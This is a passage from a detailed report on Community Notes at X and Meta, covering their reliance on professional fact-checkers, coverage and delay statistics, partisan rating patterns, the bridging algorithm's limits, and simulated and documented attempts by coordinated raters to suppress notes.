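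These figures support two readings. The first is that volunteers distribute what professionals produce, and Cofacts is the clearest example. Zhao and Naaman found that volunteers had linked to one of the two outlets in 454 of 897 matched cases where a professional article already existed. The median reply took 17 minutes when professionals had already checked the message, and about 12 hours longer when they never checked it.

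Borenstein and colleagues conclude that good notes depend on professional fact-checking. For their best evidence, they had an LLM sort 8,000 notes, half of which cited fact-checkers. Notes on posts tied to a conspiracy theory or a broader misleading narrative were twice as likely to cite a fact-checker as to cite only other sources. A volunteer can easily expose an old photograph by linking to the original, but rebutting a sprawling theory about vaccines takes research that few volunteers have time for.

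Fact-checkers also criticise how crowd-written note systems set priorities. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity with a stake in the outcome, says in *Meta Oversight Board community notes are inadequate* that professionals concentrate on the most harmful claims, while the systems at X and Meta do not. Angie Holan, who directs the IFCN, similarly told Indicator she worries that Meta's programme cannot put accurate information first.

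The data don't support the strongest claims about how much crowd-written notes depend on fact-checkers. About 93% of the helpful English notes cite no fact-checker. In 754 of 879 cases where neither outlet had yet published a check, Cofacts volunteers answered before the professionals, and they were nearly always right. But counting links understates the reliance on fact-checkers, because a volunteer may read a fact-check and then cite the official document it led to, or cite a news story that draws on one.

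The two readings are compatible if volunteers handle most simple corrections themselves and use professionals' work for the hard ones. Then cutting the number of fact-checkers would have little effect on the total number of notes but a larger effect on notes about health and conspiracy theories. The effect would be greatest in the 24 languages that, by Stewart and colleagues' count, have only one IFCN-certified organisation publishing mainly in them.

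### Persuasive language

Some researchers expected volunteers to write more emotionally or manipulatively than professionals. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026), in *Truth with a Twist*, tested this with software that detects 23 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling, flag-waving and appeals to fear. They ran it on about 2 million notes and two professional collections: the Database of Known Fakes, with 681,346 fact-checks from organisations around the world, and EUvsDisinfo, with 8,522 articles on pro-Kremlin disinformation.

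On average, notes did not contain more techniques than texts in either the Database of Known Fakes or EUvsDisinfo. Only four techniques were more common in notes than in the Database of Known Fakes, including repetition and whataboutism, which means answering a charge with a counter-charge. About half of the techniques were more common in notes than in EUvsDisinfo, which covers one subject under strict editing. The comparison may favor notes because it counts techniques per text, and a note is only a few sentences long. Fact-checking articles have more room for loaded language and often quote the claims they refute.

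Raters gave lower ratings to notes that appealed to patriotism, attacked people for their associations or misrepresented the post. But notes that exaggerated the consequences of an event received higher ratings than any other kind. If you picked one note that used this technique and one that didn't, the chance that the first had the higher rating was about 25 percentage points greater than the chance that the second did.

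Zhao and Naaman asked native speakers in Taiwan to rate fact-checks by volunteers and professionals without telling them who had written each one. The volunteers' replies scored close to the professionals' articles on objectivity and persuasiveness, and slightly higher on clarity.

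## How many misleading posts get a note, and how soon?

Most misleading posts never get a public note. In September 2026, about one in five X posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States carried a note, as did about one in 33 on Instagram. Notes that do appear usually come many hours after the post.

### Three ways to count

Published figures on how often notes appear range from 3% to 26%, largely because they divide by different totals.

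- The **publication rate** is the share of proposed notes that the platform shows.
- The **post success rate** is the share of posts with at least one proposed note that end up with a shown one.
- **Coverage** is the share of all misleading posts that carry a shown note.

Suppose 1,000 misleading posts are circulating. Volunteers propose 400 notes on 300 of them, and the platform shows 40 notes, each on a different post. The publication rate is 10% of proposed notes, the post success rate is 13% of posts with a proposed note, and coverage is 4% of all misleading posts. Coverage matters most to readers but is the hardest to measure. Nobody has a list of every misleading post, so researchers use a stand-in, such as the posts that one group of fact-checkers examined.

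| | X | Meta in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Publication rate | 9.4% (June 2026) | About 6% (September 2025) |
| Post success rate | 13.55% (first four years) | Not public |
| Coverage | Unknown; 20.5% of posts that AFP had checked (September 2026) | Unknown; 3.0% of Instagram posts that AFP had checked (September 2026) |

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues analysed notes written on X up to 1 June 2026. About 9.4% had been published, 87.1% still had the status "Needs More Ratings", and raters had rejected 3.5%. The publication rate has been around one in ten for years. Chopra (2025), in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*, reported much the same rate in July 2025. Laprevotte's data imply a slightly higher rate of 10.7% for November 2025 to August 2026, when AI wrote many of the notes.

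A low publication rate is not in itself a failure, because some proposed notes are wrong or repeat one another. Others argue that the post needs no note, and X never displays those. A platform could quickly raise its publication rate by showing bad notes.

The post success rate depends heavily on which posts researchers include. The 13.55% figure covers every post on which anyone proposed a note, including accurate posts. *The Laziness of the Crowd* reports a rate of 6.9% among 2,250 posts about vaccines that note writers had called misleading. The Center for Countering Digital Hate looked only at misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which someone had proposed an accurate note. Social Media Today reported that X was not showing those notes on 209 of the 283 posts, a success rate of about 26%. The center's 74% failure rate is often quoted as a share of notes, but it is a share of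 posts.

Meta has released much less data. In September 2025 it said that 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes and that it had published about 6% of them, or roughly 900, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). A year later it announced more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, but gave no publication rate. The 50,000 are almost certainly published notes. Meta now shows about 240 notes a day, according to Mantzarlis's *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians* (2026). If the 50,000 were all the notes written and 6% were published, the total published would be only 3,000, less than two weeks' output at that rate. X showed about 310 notes a day between November 2025 and August 2026, though its total covers the whole world.

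### How Meta can label more posts and still miss the ones fact-checkers choose

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for notes on the posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 20.5% of the X posts and 3.0% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about a children's vaccine, the health benefits of nicotine pouches, and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

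These figures measure overlap with one newsroom's choices, so they are a rough guide to coverage. The posts AFP checks are probably more likely than most to get notes, because they tend to be prominent and AFP's article gives volunteers a source to cite. Coverage of ordinary misleading posts may well be lower on both platforms. Coverage can also fall sharply in a crisis. The Oversight Board cites an analysis of five high-profile X accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in Southport, England. The accounts published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and only one of those posts received a note. The accounts drew more than 430 million views, though not all of their posts were necessarily false.

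Meta told Indicator that the new system needs time to establish itself, and repeated that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did with fact-checks. Meta's figure and Indicator's can both be right, because volunteers and professionals pick different posts. If fact-checkers used to label 100 posts a day, for example, volunteers would now label 200. But if Indicator's rate holds more widely, those 200 would include only about 3 of the 100 that fact-checkers would have chosen.

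Meta's rules encourage this difference. Meta asked fact-checkers to concentrate on claims that were "timely, trending and consequential", and it barred them from rating opinions and politicians' posts. Contributors may put a note on any public post that isn't an advertisement. Meta sorts the list of notes waiting for ratings mainly by how recent the post is and how many people have seen it. It told the Board that it does not consider the type of content or push high-priority posts up the list.

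Unlike a fact-check, a note does not carry over to duplicates of the post, according to Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. He compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.34 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025, nearly a thousand times as many. Mündges, a critic of the programme, concedes that the EU is a larger market and that he knows of no comparable American figures.

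His numbers also help interpret Meta's claim. If 240 notes a day is double the old volume, the American programme produced about 120 a day. In the EU, Meta's labels covered roughly 135,000 pieces of content a day. The American programme is unlikely to have been a thousand times smaller, so Meta is probably comparing notes with individual fact-checks and leaving out the labelled copies. If so, volunteers now deliver more verdicts than professionals did, but far fewer posts carry a label.

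Notes by American contributors also appear only to users in the United States. Meta discourages fact-checkers in other countries from rating posts by foreign publishers, so a false American post can circulate abroad with neither a note nor a fact-check.

### Meta's notes before the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote since Meta dropped its fact-checkers. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta showed between 4 October and 3 November, from the data feed behind its public page of recent notes. His daily counts ranged from 119 to 369 and roughly matched the average Meta gave him, so he probably found most of the notes.

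He had an LLM sort the notes by subject, checked 5% of its decisions by hand, and agreed with 90% of those. About a quarter of the notes (1,669) concerned US politics, with a higher share on Threads and Facebook than on Instagram. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to check. But many offered unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking facts.

When Meta says it has doubled the number of labels, it counts a note that adds an opinion the same as one that corrects a false claim about voting. The review cannot show how many false election posts went without a note, because Meta doesn't release the notes that failed. The Board wrote in its opinion that Meta planned to publish data comparable to X's, including the text, ratings and history of each note. By November 2026 the public page linked to about 40 notes from the previous day, and Meta declined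 to comment on its plans.

### How long a note takes

Estimates of the delay on X run from 18 to 66 hours. The Board cites one study in which notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post, and another that found an average delay of 26 hours between January 2021 and January 2025. *The Laziness of the Crowd* cites a median of nearly 18 hours before a health note gets any verdict, helpful or unhelpful.

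The figures differ partly because they measure the delay from different starting points. The 65.7 hours are counted from when the post was published, so they include the time before anyone wrote a note. Counting from when the note was written gives a shorter delay for the same events.

Choosing between an average and a median can matter even more, because a few notes take a very long time to appear. If five notes appear after 4, 6, 10, 20 and 290 hours, the average delay is 66 hours and the median is 10. The median better describes the typical shown note, because notes that arrive long after most people have stopped reading the post raise the average.

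These figures all exclude notes that never receive a verdict, which made up about 88% of the health notes. A short delay among successful notes is therefore weak evidence that a typical misleading post gets corrected quickly. The study with the 65.7-hour average also found that late notes are less likely to succeed, which fits Laprevotte's finding that ratings dwindle within days.

The delay may have shortened since X began allowing AI note writers and adopted the Gaussian scorer, but the holding period for new notes still sets a minimum delay.

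Even the 66-hour average is shorter than the four-day median that Wack and colleagues measured for professional fact-checks in 2022, but the two are not directly comparable. They measured the delay from a rumour's first appearance anywhere on Twitter, whereas a note's delay is measured from the individual post. A note that appears ten hours after a post therefore counts as fast, even if the rumour was already in its fifth day when the post went up.

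Meta confidentially gave the Board its average time to agreement but has published no figure. It says more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Mündges points out that a viral post usually gets most of its views in its first hours, so many other people will have seen the same posts before the note appeared.

### Notes that too few people rate

X's label "Needs More Ratings" covers two different problems. Some notes have attracted few raters, and others have attracted plenty who disagree.

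The formula penalizes notes with few ratings, so a shortage of raters makes it harder for notes to pass. The shortage arises largely because ratings are spread unevenly. Around 605,000 people rate or write at least one note a month, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, and the average note has about 60 ratings, enough for a well-liked one to pass. Since most notes still don't pass, raters must be concentrating on some notes and ignoring others.

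*The Laziness of the Crowd* tested whether raters skip claims that take work to check. Researchers asked 382 Americans how believable the claims in the 2,250 vaccine posts were and how hard they would be to fact-check, with two people judging each post. X had shown a note on 10.5% of the posts that seemed easy to check, and on 4.6% of those that seemed both believable and hard to check, which made up 22% of the sample.

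The problem arose at the rating stage. Volunteers proposed as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but the leading note on the hardest claims received nearly 25 fewer ratings than the leading note on the easiest. "Helpful" ratings dropped while "not helpful" ratings stayed about the same or fell slightly, which suggests that people were skipping these notes rather than disagreeing about them.

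Some notes on hard claims may also have deserved less support, since they had fewer links and raters complained more often that they missed key points. And if the hard claims were more often true, raters would have been right not to support notes on them. But when the researchers had an LLM with web access check every post, it was not significantly more likely to call the hard ones true.

The two people judging each post barely agreed about its difficulty, and they may not have been X contributors. Random disagreement usually hides a pattern instead of creating one, but the 4.6% is only about 23 posts, all on one subject. The finding is plausible because contributors on X, unlike participants in the experiments, choose what to rate.

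The researchers suggest that platforms send professional fact-checkers the believable claims that attract few ratings, and give contributors more credit for rating difficult notes. Either change would require a way to identify difficult claims.

### Notes that one side will not accept

More raters would not have helped in the Los Angeles mayoral election of 2026. Contributors kept wrong notes about the zero-vote rumour from appearing, as described earlier, but accurate notes did not appear either. DiResta counted 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour and together had about 25 million views. Of those notes, 51 debunked the rumour, but X showed none of them.

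The claim was easy to check. The lag in the Associated Press's results had lasted one minute, and the full update gave Spencer Pratt 21,870 new votes, more than either of his main rivals received. County records were public, and the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles called the rumour false.

The notes also had plenty of ratings. NoteTracker, a public tool that distinguishes notes with few ratings from notes whose raters disagree, classed nearly all of these notes as lacking consensus. DiResta concludes that when one political camp is committed to a claim, the rule that rewards agreement across camps lets that camp veto the correction. She thinks the system works well on scams, AI-generated images and miracle cures, because no party has a stake in them.

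She picked this case because the notes had failed, and she downloaded the data on 10 June, eight days after the vote. She also considers a more technical explanation, that a post circulating mostly within one camp may lack raters from the other because raters are drawn from people who saw the post. That seems unlikely to account for all 51 failures, given the millions of views and many public rebuttals.

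A broader ISD study of a year of notes on X also found that the consensus rule limits the system on polarizing topics, and that well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. DiResta built an automated note writer for election rumours and reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that careful wording and good sources did not guarantee publication.

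### Whether writers leave when nobody sees their notes

The system rejects nine notes in ten, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that writers are leaving more quickly than they used to. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. New writers replaced them for a while, and by late 2024 the number of people writing at least one note a month had settled at around 40,000. X can no longer recruit by opening the programme to new countries, because it now accepts contributors everywhere.

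It is much less certain that rejection drives writers away. The Board's opinion cites an earlier version of this research to support that claim, but the latest version does not establish it. The researchers compared first-time writers whose notes finished just above X's score threshold of 0.40 with those whose notes finished just below it. Luck largely decides which notes appear when scores are that close to the threshold, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

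About 69% of writers whose notes fell just below the threshold for publication went on to write a second note. The researchers estimate that publication raised this share by 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5.

In May 2025, X accidentally stopped displaying all notes for a short time, and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. Many people evidently kept writing notes, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the problem. Neither this result nor the previous one shows how contributors respond when their own notes repeatedly go undisplayed, which is probably the more common experience.

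Mündges raises a similar worry about Meta. He calculates from its figures that contributors have produced 0.036 published notes each, or one for every 28 people, and suggests that they may lose interest. But the average could also be low because most contributors only rate notes. On X, active contributors outnumber active writers by about 15 to one.

### The Oversight Board's advice and Meta's answer

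In late 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it expanded Community Notes beyond the United States. In its March 2026 answer, the Board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion, but it had "serious doubts" that notes could meaningfully address harmful misinformation, given the delays, the small number of published notes and their dependence on reliable outside sources. Because Meta had shared only a few confidential totals, the Board relied mainly on research about X and acknowledged that those findings might not apply to Meta.

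The Board advised Meta to keep notes out of countries that are in crisis or protracted conflict, have a history of large disinformation networks, or have persistent problems with internet access. It said Meta should not introduce notes in repressive states until it can show that it protects contributors' identities. The Board also urged caution around elections and in societies whose divisions do not fit a single scale. It gave more weight to harms that notes might cause, such as exposing a contributor to retaliation, than to harms they might fail to prevent. It asked Meta to report every six months on how it was applying these criteria.

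Meta classed this recommendation as "implementing in part" in its public reply, *Community Notes PAO* (2026; PAO stands for policy advisory opinion). It promised to keep the Board informed and to consider the Board's criteria, including possible delays around elections. Meta said it already tracks many of the same risks when it launches products, and it left the form and content of the reports for later discussion.

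Meta began its test in 16 Latin American countries in September. The Oversight Board (2026) responded that some of these countries certainly have the risk factors it had listed, and that it had not yet received the first report. It asked Meta to release data on the American programme before expanding further. It also said that Meta should not use the success of notes to decide whether to phase out fact-checking, because the two programmes serve different purposes.

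Meta told the Board that notes and fact-checks are fundamentally different. Yet according to the Buenos Aires Times, it also hopes that notes will become its standard way of adding context and end the need for the fact-checking programme. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if notes do a different job, their success is weak evidence that fact-checkers are unnecessary. Mündges adds that Meta has not said what publication rate, delay or coverage of viral falsehoods would lead it to keep professional fact-checking in any of the 16 countries.

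## Do raters' politics distort the result, and can ratings be manipulated?

Contributors to Community Notes mostly challenge posts from the other political side, yet professional fact-checkers agree with most of those challenges. X's scoring formula corrects for much of the bias in how people rate notes, but it cannot control which posts contributors choose to write about. The formula is less effective against organised groups, which can keep accurate notes hidden.

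### Contributors mostly flag the other side

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied Birdwatch's first contributors in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). Contributors were more likely to flag a tweet as misleading if it came from the other political side, and they thought better of notes by people who shared their politics. Many of the flags were still reasonable. According to MIT Sloan, where the team worked, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the flagged tweets, and in 86% of cases at least one agreed that the tweet was misleading. This was a lenient test because only one fact-checker had to agree.

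Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, give fuller figures for the first five months of the pilot. Twitter gave them the identities of all 4,025 participants, so they could infer each person's politics from the accounts they followed. Only 1,046 people wrote notes, and they flagged 3,151 tweets as misleading. The half with more extreme politics wrote 2,549 notes, compared with 1,610 from the more moderate half.

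Two fact-checkers then judged 461 of the tweets, and paid workers judged which party each tweet favoured. The table shows how the notes on those tweets divided.

| | Fact-checkers called the tweet misleading | Fact-checkers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet favoured the other side | 67.1% | 16.2% |
| Tweet favoured the note writer's side | 11.8% | 4.8% |

About 83% of the notes were on tweets that favoured the other side. But fact-checkers agreed with 81% of those notes and with 71% of the notes on tweets that favoured the writer's own side. Partisanship strongly affected which tweets people flagged but didn't make their flags less accurate. The sample can't show how many misleading tweets contributors ignored because they liked the message.

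In a survey by the same team, 2,380 Americans scrolled through 80 headlines and flagged any they thought were false. Nearly a third flagged nothing. The more politically motivated half (people with more political knowledge, stronger views and more dislike of the other party) placed 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines. The other half placed 5,305, 61.5% of them on false headlines. A platform that excluded committed partisans would therefore lose most of its flags, including many of the accurate ones.

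### Why random assignment limits the bias

In most of the crowd experiments, researchers decided who rated what and balanced the crowds politically, so partisan errors tended to cancel out. Suppose two posts, one favouring each party, both deserve 5 on a seven-point scale of how misleading they are. If every rater scores the other side's post a point too high and their own side's a point too low, a balanced crowd still averages 5 for both.

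Suppose instead that people choose which posts to rate. If 80% of each post's raters are opponents, both posts average 5.6, so both ratings are too harsh by the same amount. If Democrats are more active and make up 80% of the raters on both posts, the Republican post averages 5.6 and the Democratic one 4.4. Adding raters in the same proportions wouldn't correct these averages.

X's formula is designed to correct for a one-sided group of raters, but it can only score notes that somebody has written. If few Republicans write notes, misleading posts by Democrats may never get one.

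### Republicans' posts get more notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at what remains after scoring. They analysed 218,382 English notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 that called a post misleading. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts the poster followed and, when that was unclear, had an LLM read the poster's tweets.

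| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that X rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on them, and each note was about 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful. The gap was widest on health, where 82% of helpful notes were on Republicans' posts, and narrowest on the economy, at 64%.

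Republicans may have posted more misleading claims, or contributors may have leaned left and looked harder for Republican mistakes. Science 2.0's *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes On Twitter Twice As Often*, a blog post critical of the study, favours the second explanation. Partisan flagging could account for the 60/40 split in proposed notes, but it doesn't explain the difference in success rates well. If contributors had flagged Republicans on weaker grounds, those notes should have failed more often. Renault and colleagues add that the bridging algorithm should shrink any imbalance caused by a one-sided group of contributors, but the imbalance was larger among helpful notes than among proposed ones.

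They also checked whether Republicans post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats outnumbered Republicans, although the Republican share had grown considerably since Elon Musk bought the site. But a random sample gives a post with ten views the same weight as one with ten million, and contributors mostly see popular posts. If Republicans' posts reach more people, they could get more notes and more ratings per note.

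A note's success also depends on how well it is written. The difference in success rates persisted after the researchers adjusted for the topic and for the poster's followers, verified status and number of posts, but they did not adjust for the note writers' skill. If left-leaning contributors were more experienced, their notes would succeed more often even if the two parties' posts were equally misleading. The formula also sets the middle of its viewpoint scale from the ratings it receives, so a left-leaning pool of raters could shift that middle to the left.

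A cleaner test would start with a random sample of posts from both parties, including posts nobody had flagged. Researchers would hide who wrote each post and assign the posts at random to Republican and Democratic raters. If Republican raters, on their own, also judged more Republican than Democratic posts to be misleading, bias against Republicans could not explain the result.

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to that test. Among 9,000 politically active Twitter users studied during the 2020 US election, Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden supporters to be suspended later. Trump supporters had also shared far more links to untrustworthy news sites, whether a politically balanced group of lay people or Republicans alone had rated the sites. Data from 16 countries showed similar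 patterns. The study's main weakness is that the ratings cover whole sites, and an unreliable site also publishes true stories. Renault and colleagues' data cover individual posts, but the raters chose which ones to rate. Together the studies make it likely that a real difference in behaviour explains much of the gap in notes, though probably not all of it.

### The charge that fact-checkers lean left

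The same problem affects the claim that professional fact-checkers are biased against Republicans, because you can't tell from a count of verdicts whether the fact-checker is biased or one party makes more misleading claims. Suppose Republicans make 200 misleading claims and Democrats make 100. An impartial fact-checker who examines one in ten from each side will publish 20 critical verdicts on Republicans and 10 on Democrats. A biased fact-checker could publish the same numbers if each party made 150 misleading claims and she examined twice as many from Republicans.

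Much of the older evidence won't persuade someone who thinks experts are biased, because fact-checkers, journalists or academics decided what counted as unreliable. For example, *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that links to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% of the links Republican politicians shared in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democratic figure stayed below 1%.

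Community Notes provides a more independent check because fact-checkers do not decide which notes appear. Renault and colleagues argue that their result weakens the reason Musk and Zuckerberg gave for dropping fact-checkers. A platform that switches to notes will probably still label one party more often than the other.

Fact-checkers may still exaggerate a real difference between the parties. In the experiments, Republicans agreed less with journalists, and the researchers could not tell whether this was because Republicans had poorer judgement or because of the journalists' politics. Researchers could test for bias directly by giving politically balanced panels a sample of published verdicts on politicians from each party, with the fact-checker's name and the politician's party removed where possible. If the panels rejected verdicts on Republicans more often than verdicts on Democrats,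 that would be good evidence of bias.

### What a single political scale misses

X gives each rater one number for viewpoint. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is enough by fitting X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two numbers per rater. To check the second number, they withheld 2% of the ratings in a later, smaller data release and tried to predict them. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint number, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the extra numbers did not improve the predictions at all. The second number therefore reflects a real disagreement among raters, while a third adds almost nothing.

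The first number largely follows the left-right divide. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine have the most extreme values. They did not survey raters, so this interpretation is a guess. Part of the second number may reflect region or language.

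Suppose a note about a vaccine cites a public health agency. People on the left and right who trust the agency call the note helpful, and people on both sides who distrust the agency do not. X's formula records mediocre support for the note, but not that the support came from both left and right.

Notes that divide raters on the second scale seldom appear. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right division, the researchers found that X had shown 71.5% of the fifth that was least divisive on the second scale and 11.7% of the fifth that was most divisive. Adding the second scale to the formula would not be enough to publish the most divisive notes, because their helpfulness scores were low in both versions of the model.

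X would also have to change its rule. It would show fewer notes than it does now if it required agreement across both divides, and more if it accepted agreement across either one. Andreou and Sirivianos do not choose between these options. If the second scale does measure trust in institutions, requiring agreement across both would let people who distrust health agencies block notes that rely on those agencies.

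The two scales also help explain why X shows notes on some topics far more often than others. Larger figures in the middle columns mean that the notes divide raters more or lean further to one end of the scale.

| Topic | Average left-right division | Average lean on second scale | Notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 0.05 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 0.06 | 21.7% |
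| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 0.20 | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 0.44 | 0.19 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 0.05 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.03 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 0.09 | 6.3% |

Notes on Ukraine divide left- and right-leaning raters only slightly more than notes on scams do, yet X shows the Ukraine notes less than half as often. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted notes by topic using mostly English keywords, which matched only a fifth of the notes.

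### Countries and languages that fit the scale badly

The left-right scale also appears outside the United States. *Two Fault Lines* cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), who compared X's viewpoint numbers with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. The numbers matched a left-right scale and partly matched hostility to elites.

Problems are more likely where the main dispute is between ethnic, religious or regional groups. Suppose 80% of a country's raters belong to an ethnic majority and 20% to a minority, and both groups include people on the left and right. A note repeats a false belief about the minority. Everyone in the majority rates it helpful, and everyone in the minority rates it unhelpful. If raters' usual rating is 0.2, as in the earlier examples, the majority's ratings are 0.8 above it and the minority's are 0.2 below it. The average is 0.60 above it, over the threshold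 of 0.40. Because left and right agree, the viewpoint term doesn't lower the score, and with enough ratings the note would appear.

If ethnic disputes attracted most of the ratings, the fitted scale would follow the ethnic divide, and the formula would miss disagreements between left and right. One number can follow only one divide well, which is why the Oversight Board urged Meta to be careful in societies with more than one divide.

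In small languages, the shortage of raters seems to matter more than the shape of the scale. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed were in Greek script. Greek notes divided raters less than average on the left-right scale and more than average on the second. X showed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. But the median Greek note had 19 ratings, about half the global median of 37. After the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was 11.7%, no worse than the global rate. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after the adjustment, at 9.3%.

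X could show more notes in small languages by requiring fewer ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos consider this the riskiest solution, because an organised group needs the fewest people to manipulate ratings in a small community. They recommend recruiting more raters in those languages and, where there are too few, using fact-checking that doesn't depend on raters agreeing.

### Simulations of organised rating

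Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, used simulated data because researchers cannot observe the motives of real raters or the true helpfulness of real notes. They gave each simulated note a true helpfulness and a political slant, and each simulated rater a viewpoint and a level of generosity. They generated 1.84 million ratings by 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes, copying the uneven distribution of ratings on X, and ran X's public code on the result.

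The formula made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. It usually missed more than 40% of the notes that deserved to appear. In a smaller test where 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%, so a shortage of ratings probably causes much of the loss. When notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of those it published fell short of the standard. Some of these errors are minor, because publishing a note just below the threshold counts as a mistake. In the basic scenario, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

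The team then added raters who deliberately gave poor ratings to helpful notes with a particular political slant. The damage began when these raters made up about 5% of all raters. When they made up about 20%, none of the helpful notes on the targeted side appeared, while notes on the other side were unaffected. The share of the targeted side's notes that appeared fell from about 20% to about 1%.

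Suppressing helpful notes took a smaller share of raters when honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side. In the worst combination, 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted. Uncoordinated raters who attacked helpful notes of every kind broke the whole system when they made up about 12% of raters.

The breakdown comes from X's reputation filter, which ignores people whose ratings too often differ from the final outcome. It works well while hostile raters are rare. Once there are enough of them to change outcomes, their ratings match the results they have caused, and the filter stops removing them.

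About 605,000 people rate or write notes on X each month, so 5% to 20% would be roughly 30,000 to 120,000 people. Suppressing notes on one side of politics across the whole site would take a conspiracy that large, but a group interested in a handful of posts would need far fewer people. The simulation used the two main publication conditions, so it may not reflect other safeguards such as the holding period.

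### Reported attempts

Musk said in February 2025 that Community Notes was "being gamed", according to Indicator (2025). The best-documented example of manipulation is from the 2024 British general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. Two of the five were active almost only during the election. The group gave poor ratings to 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets and wrote notes arguing that the tweets needed no correction, sometimes in identical words.

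About 30% of shown notes on X later disappear, but the proportion was unusually high for notes on these tweets. The group did not always succeed, and some of its objections were correct. Five people with the same politics could rate alike without coordinating, but they would be unlikely to write identical text. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the system.

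The Federalist, a conservative outlet, made a similar accusation against Democrats in *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024). The article quotes a user of a Discord server for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign who described getting volunteers to block unwelcome notes. This is much weaker evidence, because one person's message does not show that volunteers did it or that any note disappeared as a result.

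### Defences

**Rater reputation** is X's main protection against bad raters. According to Saeed and colleagues, an early version gave more weight to people whose notes others found helpful and whose ratings matched the final result. Measuring reputation by agreement with the result causes the failure in the simulations. Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), cited in *Two Fault Lines*, would instead weight raters by demonstrated reliability, which requires an independent standard of who is reliable. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for people who consistently undervalue notes that X has published.

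Inviting raters at random makes it harder for a group to target particular notes. X already picks some contributors at random, and it could compare their ratings with those from people who found the note themselves. If the invited raters liked a note that the others overwhelmingly rejected, X would have reason to investigate. But invited people can still ignore a note, and they may be most likely to ignore the ones that take work to check.

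**A safety margin** protects notes with barely enough support. Laprevotte's rule requires a note to survive one hypothetical hostile rating. A platform could require notes to survive more, but it would then publish fewer notes or publish them later.

Monitoring publication rates could reveal an attack in progress, because in the simulations the number of published notes dropped sharply on the targeted side only. But the formula's estimates of which side a note favours also became less accurate, so a platform would need another way to classify notes. Truong and colleagues also recommend encouraging people to rate notes from all sides, because the simulated system was hardest to manipulate when raters ignored a note's politics.

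Open data lets outsiders recalculate X's scores and look for suspicious patterns. Potential manipulators can also study the published code to learn how the system works, but if it were secret, the public would have to rely on the platform to find and report manipulation.

X's public data has recently become less useful. X keeps only the latest release, and the number of ratings that Andreou and Sirivianos could use fell from 212.9 million in the 14 June 2026 release to 55.7 million in the 5 July release. They could no longer download the file behind their main results. Meta publishes no ratings, so outside researchers would have little chance of finding a group like the British one on Facebook, Instagram or Threads.

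## Do crowd-made labels change what people believe and share?

Notes change both beliefs and behaviour, though less than the best-known figures suggest. In experiments, notes help readers recognise misleading posts, mainly because they explain what is wrong. Crediting the label to ordinary users adds little. On X, people repost a misleading post about half as often once a note appears. But most reposting happens before then, so total reposts fall by only about 12% to 15%.

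### Explanations matter more than who wrote them

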